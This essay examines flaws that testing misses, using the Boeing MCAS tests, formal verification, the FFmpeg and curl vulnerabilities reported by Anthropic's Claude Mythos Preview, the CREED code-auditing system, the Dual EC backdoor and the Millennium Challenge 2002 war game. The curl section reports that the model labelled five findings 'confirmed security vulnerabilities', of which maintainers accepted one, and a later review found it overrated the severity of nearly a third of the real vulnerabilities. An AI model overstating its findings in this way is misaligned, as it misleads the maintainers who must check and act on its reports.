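The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, examined Boeing's simulator tests. Boeing's engineers moved the aircraft's stabiliser (the horizontal surface at the tail) as MCAS would have, but they did not simulate the failed sensor. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but did not have to deal with the failed sensor's other effects, which included a shaking control column and warnings about the airspeed and altitude readings.

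Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the first crash that the rating allowed Boeing to skip a more rigorous analysis of the possible failures. The rating therefore made a realistic test run seem unnecessary, although one might have shown that the rating was wrong. On the Indonesian flight, the pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

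In an early simulator session in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and considered the result catastrophic, according to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020). Boeing did not share this with the regulator. One slow response isn't enough to establish how most crews would react, but it was a good reason to run more tests.

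### What a proof leaves open

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every input, if the proof's assumptions hold. It can therefore cover programs like Dijkstra's multiplier, which had far too many inputs to test. If somebody had verified Robodebt against its business rules, the proof would have shown that the program averaged everybody's wages correctly.

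The evidence for verification is strong where it applies. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C, found 16 bugs by testing and another 144 during verification.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for the bugs that remain. They reviewed and tested three verified systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, in which several computers cooperate to store data or process requests. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results:

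| Where the bug lay | Bugs | What was wrong with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the operating system and network | 11 | An assumption in A was false |
| Specification | 3 | S did not express what the designers wanted |
| Verification tools | 2 | The tools could not be trusted to check the proof |

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate their work, so the proofs had worked. They also built a testing tool for the boundaries between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs they did find.

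*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports a similar pattern in CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. None of the known problems were in the parts verified by proof. Most were in the last stage, which prints the instructions and which the proof does not cover.

A specification can also be so weak that a faulty program satisfies it. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes errors that had remained in the specifications of verified code for years. To keep a proof manageable, engineers often replace a procedure with a stub, a simplified description of what it does. In one case, a faulty stub hid an error in the specification. Some of the conditions the proof was supposed to check were unreachable, so the prover accepted them without checking anything.

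One way to find a weak specification is to put faults in the program and check that the prover rejects them. In *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019), the author made 32 faulty versions of a verified program, and the prover rejected each of them. This method would not have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's rule, because the specification was strict enough to catch such faults but required the wrong calculation. If a programmer changed the program to divide a full year's wages by 25 instead of 26, a prover working from the business rules would reject the changed version and accept the original.

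Verification could have helped if somebody had written the specification from the Social Security Act instead of the business rules. The specification would then have required the program to use the income each person earned in each fortnight. Any attempt to prove that the program met this requirement would have failed, because the man and the woman in the example have identical records and need different answers. But whoever wrote the specification would first have had to decide that the Act ruled out averaging, and the two departments disagreed about that in 2014.

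## Security flaws in FFmpeg and curl that years of testing did not show

Robodebt's rule produced wrong debts from the start. Other flaws do no harm until somebody supplies an unusual input, like the mistyped century in the library's late-fee program. When outsiders can send data to a program, such a flaw may be a security vulnerability, because an attacker can search for an input that triggers it.

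In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, found flaws in the video library FFmpeg and the data transfer tool curl, two open-source programs that had been through years of automated testing. The claim about FFmpeg came with a run that crashed the program. The claims about curl came from reading the code, and curl's maintainers rejected most of them.

### Running a line is not testing it

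Programmers often look for dangerous inputs by fuzzing, or feeding a program vast numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google runs OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects. In its early days it processed 10 trillion inputs a day, and it found 17 security vulnerabilities in FFmpeg.

A program rejects most purely random files at once as malformed, so modern fuzzers use feedback. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that the common ones record each jump from one block of instructions to another. When an input causes a new jump, the fuzzer keeps that input and tries variations on it. This method leads the fuzzer into new code but does not favor inputs that only try new values in code that has already run.

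GitHub illustrates the problem with a web-server function that divides by 4,312 minus a number chosen by the user. If the user chooses 4,312, the program divides by zero. A fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without finding the bug. The first run had already covered the line containing the division, so the fuzzer did not rank 4,311 above 17, even though 4,311 is closer to the number that triggers the bug.

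The library could have a similar bug. Suppose its program records the card number of whoever has each book, and uses 9999 to mean that the book is on the shelf. The program works until the library issues card number 9999. Every book that borrower takes home then appears to be on the shelf. Tests with the first 500 cards could run every line of the program and still pass.

Fuzzing can miss flaws because it never runs the code that contains them. After seven years in OSS-Fuzz, the fuzzers for the multimedia framework GStreamer ran only about 19% of its code, and a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in the framework. Fuzzers also limit the size of each input and typically allow each run only a few thousandths of a second, so they can miss flaws that need large inputs or long runs. One flaw in the PDF library Poppler appears only after a counter has gone up about four billion times,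 and triggering it in a demonstration took 12 hours.

### The slice number that meant "no owner"

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the flaw in FFmpeg's code for H.264, a common video format that divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. To smooth the picture, FFmpeg sometimes uses the pixels of a neighbouring block, but only if that block is in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table with the number of each block's slice.

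The table holds 16-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 65,535, and the programmers reserved 65,535 to mean "no owner". But FFmpeg numbered the slices with a separate 32-bit counter and set no upper limit, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one also gets the number 65,535. When FFmpeg checks whether a position outside the picture belongs to that slice, the two numbers match, so it treats a nonexistent block as real, writes outside the permitted memory and crashes.

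The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical, because they think it would be hard to use for a serious attack. FFmpeg's developers have since fixed it.

Random files almost never reach the flaw. Suppose that after each slice, a random file has a 99.9% chance of containing another valid one. The chance of getting from the first slice to the 65,536th is then 0.999^65,535, or about 3 in 10^29. Even at 10 trillion files a day, the expected wait would be about eight trillion years.

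Real fuzzers do much better than this because they build on earlier inputs, but their feedback helps little here. A frame with 50,000 slices may cause the same jumps as a frame with five, so a fuzzer that records only jumps cannot detect that it is getting closer. The usual limits on input size may also be an obstacle. At 16 bytes per slice, a frame with 65,536 slices would fill a megabyte, the largest input that the fuzzer AFL accepts.

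A reader of the code can find the flaw by combining three facts: the table holds 16-bit numbers, one of those numbers has a special meaning, and nothing limits the slice counter. The programmers had assumed that no frame would contain 65,536 slices. The assumption was reasonable, since ordinary video has only a handful per frame, but the code did not enforce it. A reader who notices the assumption can see that a frame with that many slices would break it.

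In rough outline, Anthropic's model read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to check them. Several hundred attempts on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also turned up other vulnerabilities. People had read the same code for years without noticing the problem, so reading code, like testing it, does not guarantee finding such a flaw.

### The claim of five million hits

Anthropic's announcement *Project Glasswing* (2026), published with the technical account on 7 April, claimed that automated testing tools had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic gave no source for the number and did not explain how it had counted. The technical account states only that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw. PiunikaWeb repeated the figure the next day and attributed it to Anthropic, so its article is not independent confirmation.

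The number of times a line has run is poor evidence that it is safe. Even if the figure of five million hits is right, FFmpeg could reach it with about 25 seconds of video. A high-definition frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 8,160 blocks, so if FFmpeg ran the line once per block, it would reach five million hits after 613 frames. None of those hits would trigger the flaw unless a frame had enough slices.

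### What a crash detector can settle

Carlini and colleagues checked the possible flaws the model reported with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it reads or writes memory it should not access. AddressSanitizer is an implicit oracle, meaning that it needs no specification. They call it a "perfect crash oracle" and report that they had found no false positives in FFmpeg. They had also sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by an older model, all of which proved to be real.

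The absence of false positives depends partly on the choice of flaws. Carlini and colleagues focused on memory errors, in part because they are easy to verify. If a suspected memory error never triggers the detector, the researchers can discard it before anyone else sees it. The absence of false positives therefore shows that this check worked, but not how often the model's initial findings were correct.

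Triggering an error in a test also does not prove that an attacker could exploit it. In June 2026, curl's fuzzing system triggered a memory error inside OpenSSL, an encryption library that curl can use. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, reported it privately in case it was a security problem, but it turned out not to be one, according to his weekly email, *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*.

Anthropic had expert contractors check the severity ratings its model gave in 198 reports. Their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of the reports and were within one level in 98%. If the contractors saw the model's ratings first, these figures may overstate how often independent experts would agree with the model.

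A larger check, reported in Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), was less favourable. It covered 1,752 reports that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, found that 1,587 (90.6%) described real vulnerabilities, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. They gave nearly a third of the real vulnerabilities a lower rating than the model had. The 89% is therefore not a reliable guide to how far to trust the model's severity ratings in general.

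### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) reports that someone with access to Mythos scanned curl for him. The report arrived on 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code, and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one and rated its severity as low. Three of the others were shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation for programmers, and the remaining one was an ordinary bug.

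During the scan, AI agents read the files, and the model then checked each suspicion by rereading the source code. "Confirmed" apparently meant that the model still classed the claim as correct after this check. The scan found no memory errors, so AddressSanitizer could not have settled any of the five claims.

Running the code might not have settled the three documented cases. Suppose the library's fee routine comes with a note telling other programmers to check the return date before using it. A critic who runs the routine with the year 1926 will get a negative fee, but its author already knows that. They disagree about who should have checked the date. The judge has to read the note and decide whether it is reasonable to leave the check to other programmers, who can still make mistakes when a shortcoming is documented. curl's maintainers had a stake in that question because they were responsible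 for both the code and its documentation.

The scan was much more reliable on the roughly twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities. Stenberg found barely any false positives among them. The model could evidently find real mistakes by reading code, but it was worse at identifying which ones were security problems, at least in these five cases.

The accepted vulnerability concerned connections that curl keeps open to reuse. Some protocols begin a connection without encryption and then switch to it. Curl's *wrong STARTTLS connection reuse* (2026) explains that, for these protocols, curl did not check whether an open connection had the encryption settings a new transfer required. So it could send data over a connection with the wrong settings.

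Nothing crashes when this happens, and the transfer may appear to succeed, so a fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss the flaw. A tester could catch it by making two transfers with different settings and checking whether the second reused the first one's connection, but would first have to think of the rule that curl was breaking.

Experts also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. curl rated it "Low", while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-8286* rated it "Important", with a score of 8.1 out of 10. Red Hat, which distributes curl with its own software, was concerned about people who use these protocols to send sensitive data. Red Hat also notes that scores can differ between suppliers because they depend on how each one builds the software. A test showing the wrong connection would not resolve the disagreement, because it was about the flaw's consequences.

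Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it found flaws much better than earlier AI tools. But curl was a hard test for the model, since those tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and the easiest bugs were gone. Many vulnerabilities remained in curl, although only one of the model's findings was accepted. The next version, released on 24 June, came with a record 18 published vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg. One had been in curl since March 2001.

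### Auditing the programmer's assumptions

Stenberg noticed that AI tools can compare code with its comments, with the rules of a protocol and with the way other libraries work. These are all sources of information about what the programmer believed. Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, built a system called CREED that looks for such beliefs deliberately. It gives a language model one function at a time and asks it to work through the following steps:

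1. Identify what the code does, both in detail and as a whole.
2. Infer what the programmer must have believed for this to be safe.
3. Decide whether the belief is reasonable by normal security standards.
4. Work out the conditions under which the belief would be false.
5. Report any potential vulnerability, with its cause and the conditions for it.

The first two columns of examples below come from Liu and Böhme. The third applies the same steps to the FFmpeg flaw.

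| Step | Sign-in page | Payment system | FFmpeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the code does | Gives the same error for an unknown user and a wrong password | Checks the site and the payment's status before cancelling a payment | Uses 65,535 to mark blocks with no owner |
| Programmer's belief | Outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart | Anyone with the right site may cancel | No slice will have this number |
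| Is it reasonable? | Yes | No | Yes, for ordinary video |
| When it fails | One reply takes longer than the other | A user cancels somebody else's payment | A frame has 65,536 slices |

Liu and Böhme tested CREED on 50 functions with recently published vulnerabilities, taken from 45 projects in ten programming languages. Conventional tools that analyse code without running it look for general patterns, such as using memory after the program has released it. Liu and Böhme judged that no general pattern could describe 21 of the 50 flaws, because these flaws depended on things such as who had permission to do what.

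CREED correctly explained 39 of the 50 known flaws, including 15 of those 21. The best competing method, which used the same language model, explained 34. CREED produced 310 findings in all, so a person who read every one would read an average of 7.9 for each known flaw it explained, compared with 11.3 for the competing method.

Liu and Böhme checked the first finding for each function and judged 37 of the 50 genuine, including 14 vulnerabilities they had not been looking for. The share of genuine findings would probably be lower in ordinary use, because every function in the test contained a known vulnerability, unlike most functions in a normal program.

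In 10 of the 13 false findings, CREED correctly identified the conditions under which a belief would fail, but code elsewhere in the program prevented those conditions from arising. This kind of mistake is easier to catch when a critic names the conditions, because the judge can then ask a maintainer whether anything rules them out. CREED also missed some flaws because they depended on rules it could not infer from the code. In one program, for example, users who were not allowed to download a file were not supposed to share it either.

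Liu and Böhme also gave each function's repaired version to CREED. In 33 of the 50 cases, CREED reported the known flaw in the original but not in the repaired version. In six, it reported the flaw in both, which suggests it was responding to something other than the defect. A judge who can't read code could use the same check whenever the critic proposes a repair.

Filtering CREED's findings by argument alone worked poorly. Liu and Böhme had three other AI agents debate the findings in a mock court and discard those they found unconvincing. This cut the number of findings to read to 2.8 per known flaw, but the agents also discarded more than half of the correct explanations, reducing the number of known flaws explained from 39 to 18.

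CREED produces explanations rather than test runs that fail, so someone still has to check the explanations. This checking is already delaying repairs. By 22 May, Anthropic's model had listed 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report them more slowly so they had time to write fixes.

A judge with little expert help can reasonably ask a critic to name the programmer's assumption and the conditions that would break it and, where possible, to provide a run that shows the result. In the FFmpeg case, the critic could supply all three. If the critic can supply only the assumption, the judge should give the claim less weight until an expert has examined it. But the judge should not reject every claim that comes without a run, because some weaknesses, such as the one in the random number generator Dual EC, can be demonstrated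 only by someone who holds a secret.

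## Dual EC: a random number generator whose flaw lay in its constants

Encryption software needs numbers that outsiders can't predict. It keeps some of them secret, as keys, and sends others unencrypted over the network, for instance when two computers set up a connection. A computer can collect only a little true randomness from its hardware, so a program called a pseudorandom number generator uses it to produce a long series of numbers. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can calculate the rest of the series, so an eavesdropper who could work out the state from a public number could also calculate the secret keys that followed.

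The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards for the government's unclassified computer systems, published Dual EC in June 2006 as one of four approved random number generators. The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps protect American communications and intercepts foreign ones, designed it. Dual EC contains two constants, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that exposes the generator's state.

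### How the secret number works

An elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. In cryptography, the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours wrap around at 12. A fixed rule adds two points to give a third, and sP means s copies of the point P added together. A computer can calculate sP quickly, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP.

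Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the basic algorithm. The two constants are points on a standard curve, P and Q. The state is a 256-bit number s, and x(R) stands for the x-coordinate of a point R. In each round, the generator calculates two things:

- The output is x(sQ) without its first 16 bits, which leaves 30 bytes.
- The next state is x(sP).

Suppose an eavesdropper sees one output and knows a number e such that P = eQ. Leaving the missing bits aside for a moment, the attack has three steps:

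1. The output is the x-coordinate of the point R = sQ. The curve's equation gives two possible y-coordinates, and either will do.
2. The eavesdropper calculates eR = e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP.
3. The x-coordinate of sP is the next state, which gives every later output.

The 16 missing bits add little work. There are 65,536 ways to fill them in, only about half give a point on the curve, and the start of the next output shows which one is right.

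The curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2, with arithmetic modulo 17, is small enough to check by hand. Let Q = (5, 1) and P = 3Q = (10, 6), so that e = 3, and suppose the generator drops no bits from its output. In state 2 it outputs 6, because 2Q = (6, 3), and moves to state 16, because 2P = (16, 13). An eavesdropper who knows e and sees the 6 can multiply (6, 3) by 3 to get (16, 13), which gives the next state, 16, and the next output, x(16Q) = 10. An outsider could find e on this curve by trying at most 18 values, but the standard curve has about 2^256 possible values, and no known shortcut makes the search feasible.

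### Why no run settles the question

Shumow and Ferguson pointed out in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90 Dual Ec Prng* that for any P and Q on the standard curves, there is some number e such that P = eQ. The dispute is about whether anyone knows e. The NSA could have picked a secret number, calculated Q from it, and then either kept or destroyed the number. The program would be identical in both cases and would give the same output in every run, so testing it can't reveal whether the NSA kept the number.

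This makes Dual EC's flaw harder to detect than the six copies of the fee rule, which anyone can see by reading the program. A test would fail only if it included an opponent who knew e. That opponent could prove they knew e by publishing it, because anyone could then check that eQ equals P. But the only people who might be able to provide this proof are the ones under suspicion, and no test run could prove that nobody knows e.

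NIST's certification tests accepted only the published constants, so a company that replaced them with safer ones could not get that version certified.

### The bias that researchers did detect

Dual EC also had a flaw that outsiders could measure. Only about half of all 256-bit numbers are x-coordinates of points on the curve. Each 30-byte output leaves out 16 bits, which can be filled in 65,536 ways. On average, 32,768 of these give a valid point, but the number typically varies by about 128, or 0.4%, so some outputs are slightly more likely than others.

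The Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen reported a bias in Dual EC to NIST in March 2006. He considered its practical impact modest but thought a generator of this type should not have it. Two researchers in Eindhoven improved his attack in May. NIST published the standard in June with the bias intact. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who later reviewed the affair, wrote that NIST did so at the NSA's urging (NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, 2014).

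The bias and the suspected trapdoor are different flaws. Anyone can detect the bias, but it doesn't reveal the generator's internal state. Schneier, in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?*, judged the bias too small to make the generator unusable. The trapdoor would reveal that state, but only to someone who knows the secret number e.

Even so, the same repair would have dealt with both the bias and the back door. Shumow and Ferguson suggested discarding half of the bits instead of 16. The variation would then shrink from 0.4% to about one part in 2^64, and someone who knew e would have to try 2^128 ways of filling in the missing bits. Felten speculated that this might be why the NSA argued against fixing the bias.

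### From a possible trapdoor to a probable one

Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, presented the attack at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not know e, the secret number relating the published constants, so they picked their own and calculated a new Q from it. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. This proved that whoever chose the constants could have built in a trapdoor. They stressed that they were not accusing NIST of doing so on purpose and did not know whether the designer had the secret number.

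Some people involved in the standard already knew about the problem. Two employees of Certicom, a Canadian cryptography company, had described the attack in a patent application in January 2005. Ferguson reported it that year to the industry committee drafting a parallel standard, according to John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer who worked on both. NIST responded by adding an appendix explaining how to generate other constants, but it advised users to keep the published ones and still required them for certification.

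After the 2007 presentation, NIST wrote to the security writer Bruce Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept Dual EC in the standard. The reply was weak evidence that nobody had them, because NIST would also have had no evidence if the NSA had them and kept quiet.

The origin of the constants was more incriminating. In October 2004 Kelsey had emailed Don Johnson, who presented Dual EC at NIST's workshop that year, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence "the public key for some random private key". That would mean somebody had picked a number and multiplied P by it to get Q, and e is easy to compute from that number. If Johnson was right, the NSA must have had the secret at least briefly, though it may not have kept it. Johnson also said the NSA had rejected another way of generating Q and had forbidden him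 to discuss it publicly. The emails became public only in 2014, when Kelsey said he had not understood their significance at the time.

The NSA told the committee that it had generated the constants "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for certification. Those devices were a reason to allow the NSA's constants, but not to require everyone else to use them. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer who took part in the 2014 review, pointed out that two computers can communicate without using the same random number generator, so other constants would not have disrupted existing devices.

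Dual EC was also thousands of times slower than the alternatives, which anyone could confirm by running it. In workshop slides, Johnson justified this by claiming "increased assurance", since the design relied on a well-known hard problem. Designers sometimes give up speed for security, so slowness alone is weak evidence of bad intent. But the bias had undermined the claim of extra assurance, and Schneier (2007), in *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, saw no engineering reason to include a generator that nobody would willingly use. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, offered an innocent explanation in 2014, saying that the NSA wanted the generator for itself and expected its slowness to deter everyone else from using it.

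A revision in March 2007 added to the suspicion. Under the 2006 version, software could mix fresh input into the state at each request, which often blocked the attack. The revision added a step that made the attack workable again. The step's official purpose was to protect past outputs from anyone who stole the current state. Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler, faster change would have done this without helping an attacker.

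### The press reports of 2013

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on classified NSA documents, leaked by Edward Snowden, that described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and to influence standards. According to the *New York Times*, internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness the Microsoft researchers had found. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in its BSAFE software. That payment is hard to reconcile with George's account that the NSA expected nobody else to use the generator.

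These reports were evidence of intent, but they did not include the number e, and the mathematics had not changed since 2007. The reaction was still much faster than it had been then. NIST advised against using Dual EC within days. On 19 September, RSA warned developers against using its own default generator, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). NIST removed Dual EC from its draft standard in April 2014.

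That month, Bernstein, his colleagues and several other researchers also posted an attack on real encryption software. They replaced the constants in four software libraries with their own and tried to break the kind of encrypted connections that protect websites. On a cluster of 16 processors, the attack took less than three seconds against one version of BSAFE, about an hour against another, and up to three hours against Microsoft's library. In May, George said that nobody had yet done this with their own constants, although the results were already public.

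One of the four, a certified version of the OpenSSL library, failed its own self-test whenever it used Dual EC. The researchers had to repair it before attacking it. Probably nobody had ever used Dual EC with that version, so the number of certified products is a poor measure of how many people were exposed.

### The review of 2014

NIST asked its advisory committee to examine what had gone wrong, and the committee appointed seven outside experts. They had only a few weeks, many of the original documents were still awaiting clearance, and nobody from the NSA attended their main meeting. They disagreed about how strong the case for a trapdoor was. Felten thought one was "highly likely", and Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, thought the standard "almost certainly" contained one. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear signs that NIST or the NSA had deliberately undermined the algorithm.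 Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but he could not tell whether it had been complicit.

NIST's staff told the experts that they had asked themselves "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when they should have asked whether to include an algorithm that could have one. The staff could not answer the first question without information that the NSA controlled, but Shumow and Ferguson's experiment is enough to answer the second. NIST would have lost little by leaving out Dual EC even if it had no trapdoor, because the standard contained three faster generators, so a modest chance of a trapdoor was reason enough to reject it. The researchers who document the attack on the Project Bullrun website also do not try to settle whether the designers put in a back door.

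NIST had been poorly placed to judge the NSA's advice because it had no expert on elliptic curves at the time. Kelsey had written "I'm really blowing smoke here" beside a draft passage on Dual EC's security and asked for help. NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that the agency hire more specialists and be able to reject the NSA's advice. NIST (2015) reported back on the recommendations the following February.

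### Juniper's replaced constant

In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of some of its firewalls. Juniper used Dual EC with its own Q, and outside researchers discovered that someone had replaced that Q with another. In *Juniper's backdoor*, Wong (2015) explained how a person with the matching secret number could recover the generator's state. Juniper issued a patch and, a few weeks later, said it would remove Dual EC from the product.

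An intruder would have had little reason to change the constant without knowing the matching number, so the incident strongly suggests that somebody used the weakness. It does not show that the NSA kept e for the constants in the standard, because Juniper used different ones.

### Constants that anyone can reproduce

The usual remedy is to generate constants by a public procedure that anyone can repeat. Certicom's 2005 patent application described one for Dual EC. The designer chooses a string of text and applies a hash function, which turns any text into a number and is practically impossible to reverse. This number becomes the x-coordinate of Q. If no point on the curve has that x-coordinate, the designer tries another string.

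A dishonest designer would have to pick a secret number, calculate Q from it, and then find a string whose hash matched that Q, which is infeasible. P must also be fixed beforehand or generated the same way, because otherwise the designer could generate Q honestly and then set P = eQ.

In an appendix, NIST required anyone who wanted to use other constants to follow this procedure, but it never required the NSA to do so. Felten thought NIST could easily have held a public ceremony to choose new constants.

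The remedy moves the burden of proof from the critic to the designer. In 2007, NIST in effect expected critics to show that somebody held the secret number, which no honest outsider could do. If constants must be reproducible, the designer has to supply the string that was hashed to produce them, and a judge who knows nothing about elliptic curves can run the hash function and compare its output with the constants. If the designer can't supply the string, the judge can reject the constants without deciding whether anyone acted in bad faith.

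The rule can also exclude good constants. In the 1970s the NSA changed some internal tables in the Data Encryption Standard, an earlier government cipher, and did not explain why. Critics suspected sabotage. Cryptographers outside the NSA later discovered a powerful attack and realised that the changes protected the cipher against it. A strict rule against unexplained constants would have blocked those changes and left the cipher weaker. However, the critics had good reason to be suspicious, because the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which did weaken the cipher.

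Avoiding the trapdoor may also require new constants and new certification for existing devices. Certicom held patents on ways of avoiding it, so using the company's procedure might have required a licence.

A designer who controls the starting string can rig a constant even if others can reproduce it. NIST's standard for digital signatures includes elliptic curves generated by hashing strings that the NSA supplied. NIST has confirmed that the strings produce the curves, but it does not know how many other strings the NSA tried. Felten explains that if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it could try about a million strings, submit one that gave a weak curve, and pass the check. He had no evidence that the NSA knew of such curves, and NIST said that researchers had found no class of weak curves large enough to make this practical.

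Choosing the string in public would prevent that search, but somebody still has to choose the procedure. If a designer must make six decisions, such as which hash function to use and how to format the text, and each has ten reasonable options, the designer can choose from a million procedures. Bernstein (2016), in *Standardization for the black hat*, refers to a mock guide for saboteurs called "How to manipulate curve standards". A procedure with fewer arbitrary decisions leaves less room for such manipulation.

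Even if a standard's constants are reproducible, a supplier or an intruder can put different ones in a product, as happened at Juniper. Felten therefore preferred designs in which no choice of constants would help an attacker. Applying a final one-way step to Dual EC's output would have achieved this, because nobody could then recover the point sQ, and without that point, knowing e would be useless.

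## Millennium Challenge 2002: a war game and an opponent its planners had not modelled

The certification tests for Dual EC left out the one opponent who could have exploited it. A war game is supposed to include an opponent, because military plans often fail as a result of what the enemy does. In the summer of 2002 the US military held Millennium Challenge, its most expensive war game up to then, to test a new way of fighting. The officer playing the enemy sank much of the American fleet within minutes. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what he could do, and the American side won.

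### What the game was for

The US Joint Forces Command developed ways for the different armed services to fight together. Congress had told it to run experiments "under realistic conditions", according to the National Research Council's *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004). The command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the game as an assessment of "Rapid Decisive Operations", a concept for winning wars much faster. One part was effects-based operations, which combine force with diplomatic, economic and other pressure. Another was operational net assessment, a method of pooling intelligence so that commanders could predict how an enemy would respond to each action.

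*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the game from the final report and interviews with senior officials. The game cost $250 million, took two years to prepare and involved 13,500 people, some in live exercises and others at computers. In the scenario, set in 2007, an American force called Blue faced a force called Red, which most people took to represent Iran or Iraq. Blue had 350 players under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, and Red had 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general.

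Van Riper already distrusted the command's games. In a game the year before, the controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. When Van Riper complained, the command promised that the next game would be honest. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, said publicly before that game began that Red could win.

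### The attack and the count of ships

Blue was good at intercepting electronic messages, so Red avoided sending them. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) explains that couriers carried Red's most sensitive orders and that control towers used flashing lights to direct aircraft before take-off. Blue then issued an ultimatum that Red could not accept. The US government had recently announced a policy of pre-emptive attack, and a second group of Blue's amphibious ships was entering the Gulf, so Van Riper decided to strike first.

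According to Zenko, Red fired missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives rammed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed Aegis, the radar system that tracks incoming missiles and tries to intercept them, and sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships. Van Riper remembered it taking five or ten minutes.

Accounts of the losses differ. Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* also reports 19 ships, but Wikipedia's *Millennium Challenge 2002* lists 16: one carrier, ten cruisers and five amphibious ships. The difference may depend on whether ships put out of action count as lost. The game's controllers ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that they based this ruling on the minimum number of ships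 Blue needed to continue. If so, they were deciding how to continue the game, and their figure should not be treated as another estimate of the damage.

Van Riper's report lists small boats among the assets that had "minimal effects", so the game is much better evidence about massed missiles than about speedboats. The speedboats have still become the best-known part of the story. The National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) presents the game as a warning about simple weapons.

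### The restart

After the sinking, Kernan still had real troops waiting to practise a landing, and he had the transport aircraft for only 36 hours, so he told the controllers to refloat the virtual ships. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the decision by saying that a force killed on the first day would otherwise do nothing for the next 13 days. This is a good argument for restarting the exercise, but restarting does not cancel the first result.

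According to Zenko, Bell's forces learned from the attack and fended off later ones. This counts in Blue's favour only for the period when Red chose its own moves. On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders to Red's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. It could not fire at the aircraft carrying Blue's troops or use its chemical weapons. Under that day's rules for the night shift, only Blue could start a land battle. A week later Blue's planners found that they lacked the forces to take four disputed islands, so the controllers told Red to surrender two of them.

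Van Riper gave up command six days into the game and stayed on as an adviser. He concluded in his report that the result was "preordained" from at least 31 July. Kernan denied at a press briefing in September that the organisers had decided anything in advance. Yet his command acknowledged in its final report, as Zenko quotes it, that the organisers constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted". The public waited about ten years for that report. Van Riper's came out only in 2024, after five agencies had spent eleven years on a request to declassify it.

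### What Blue's victory could show

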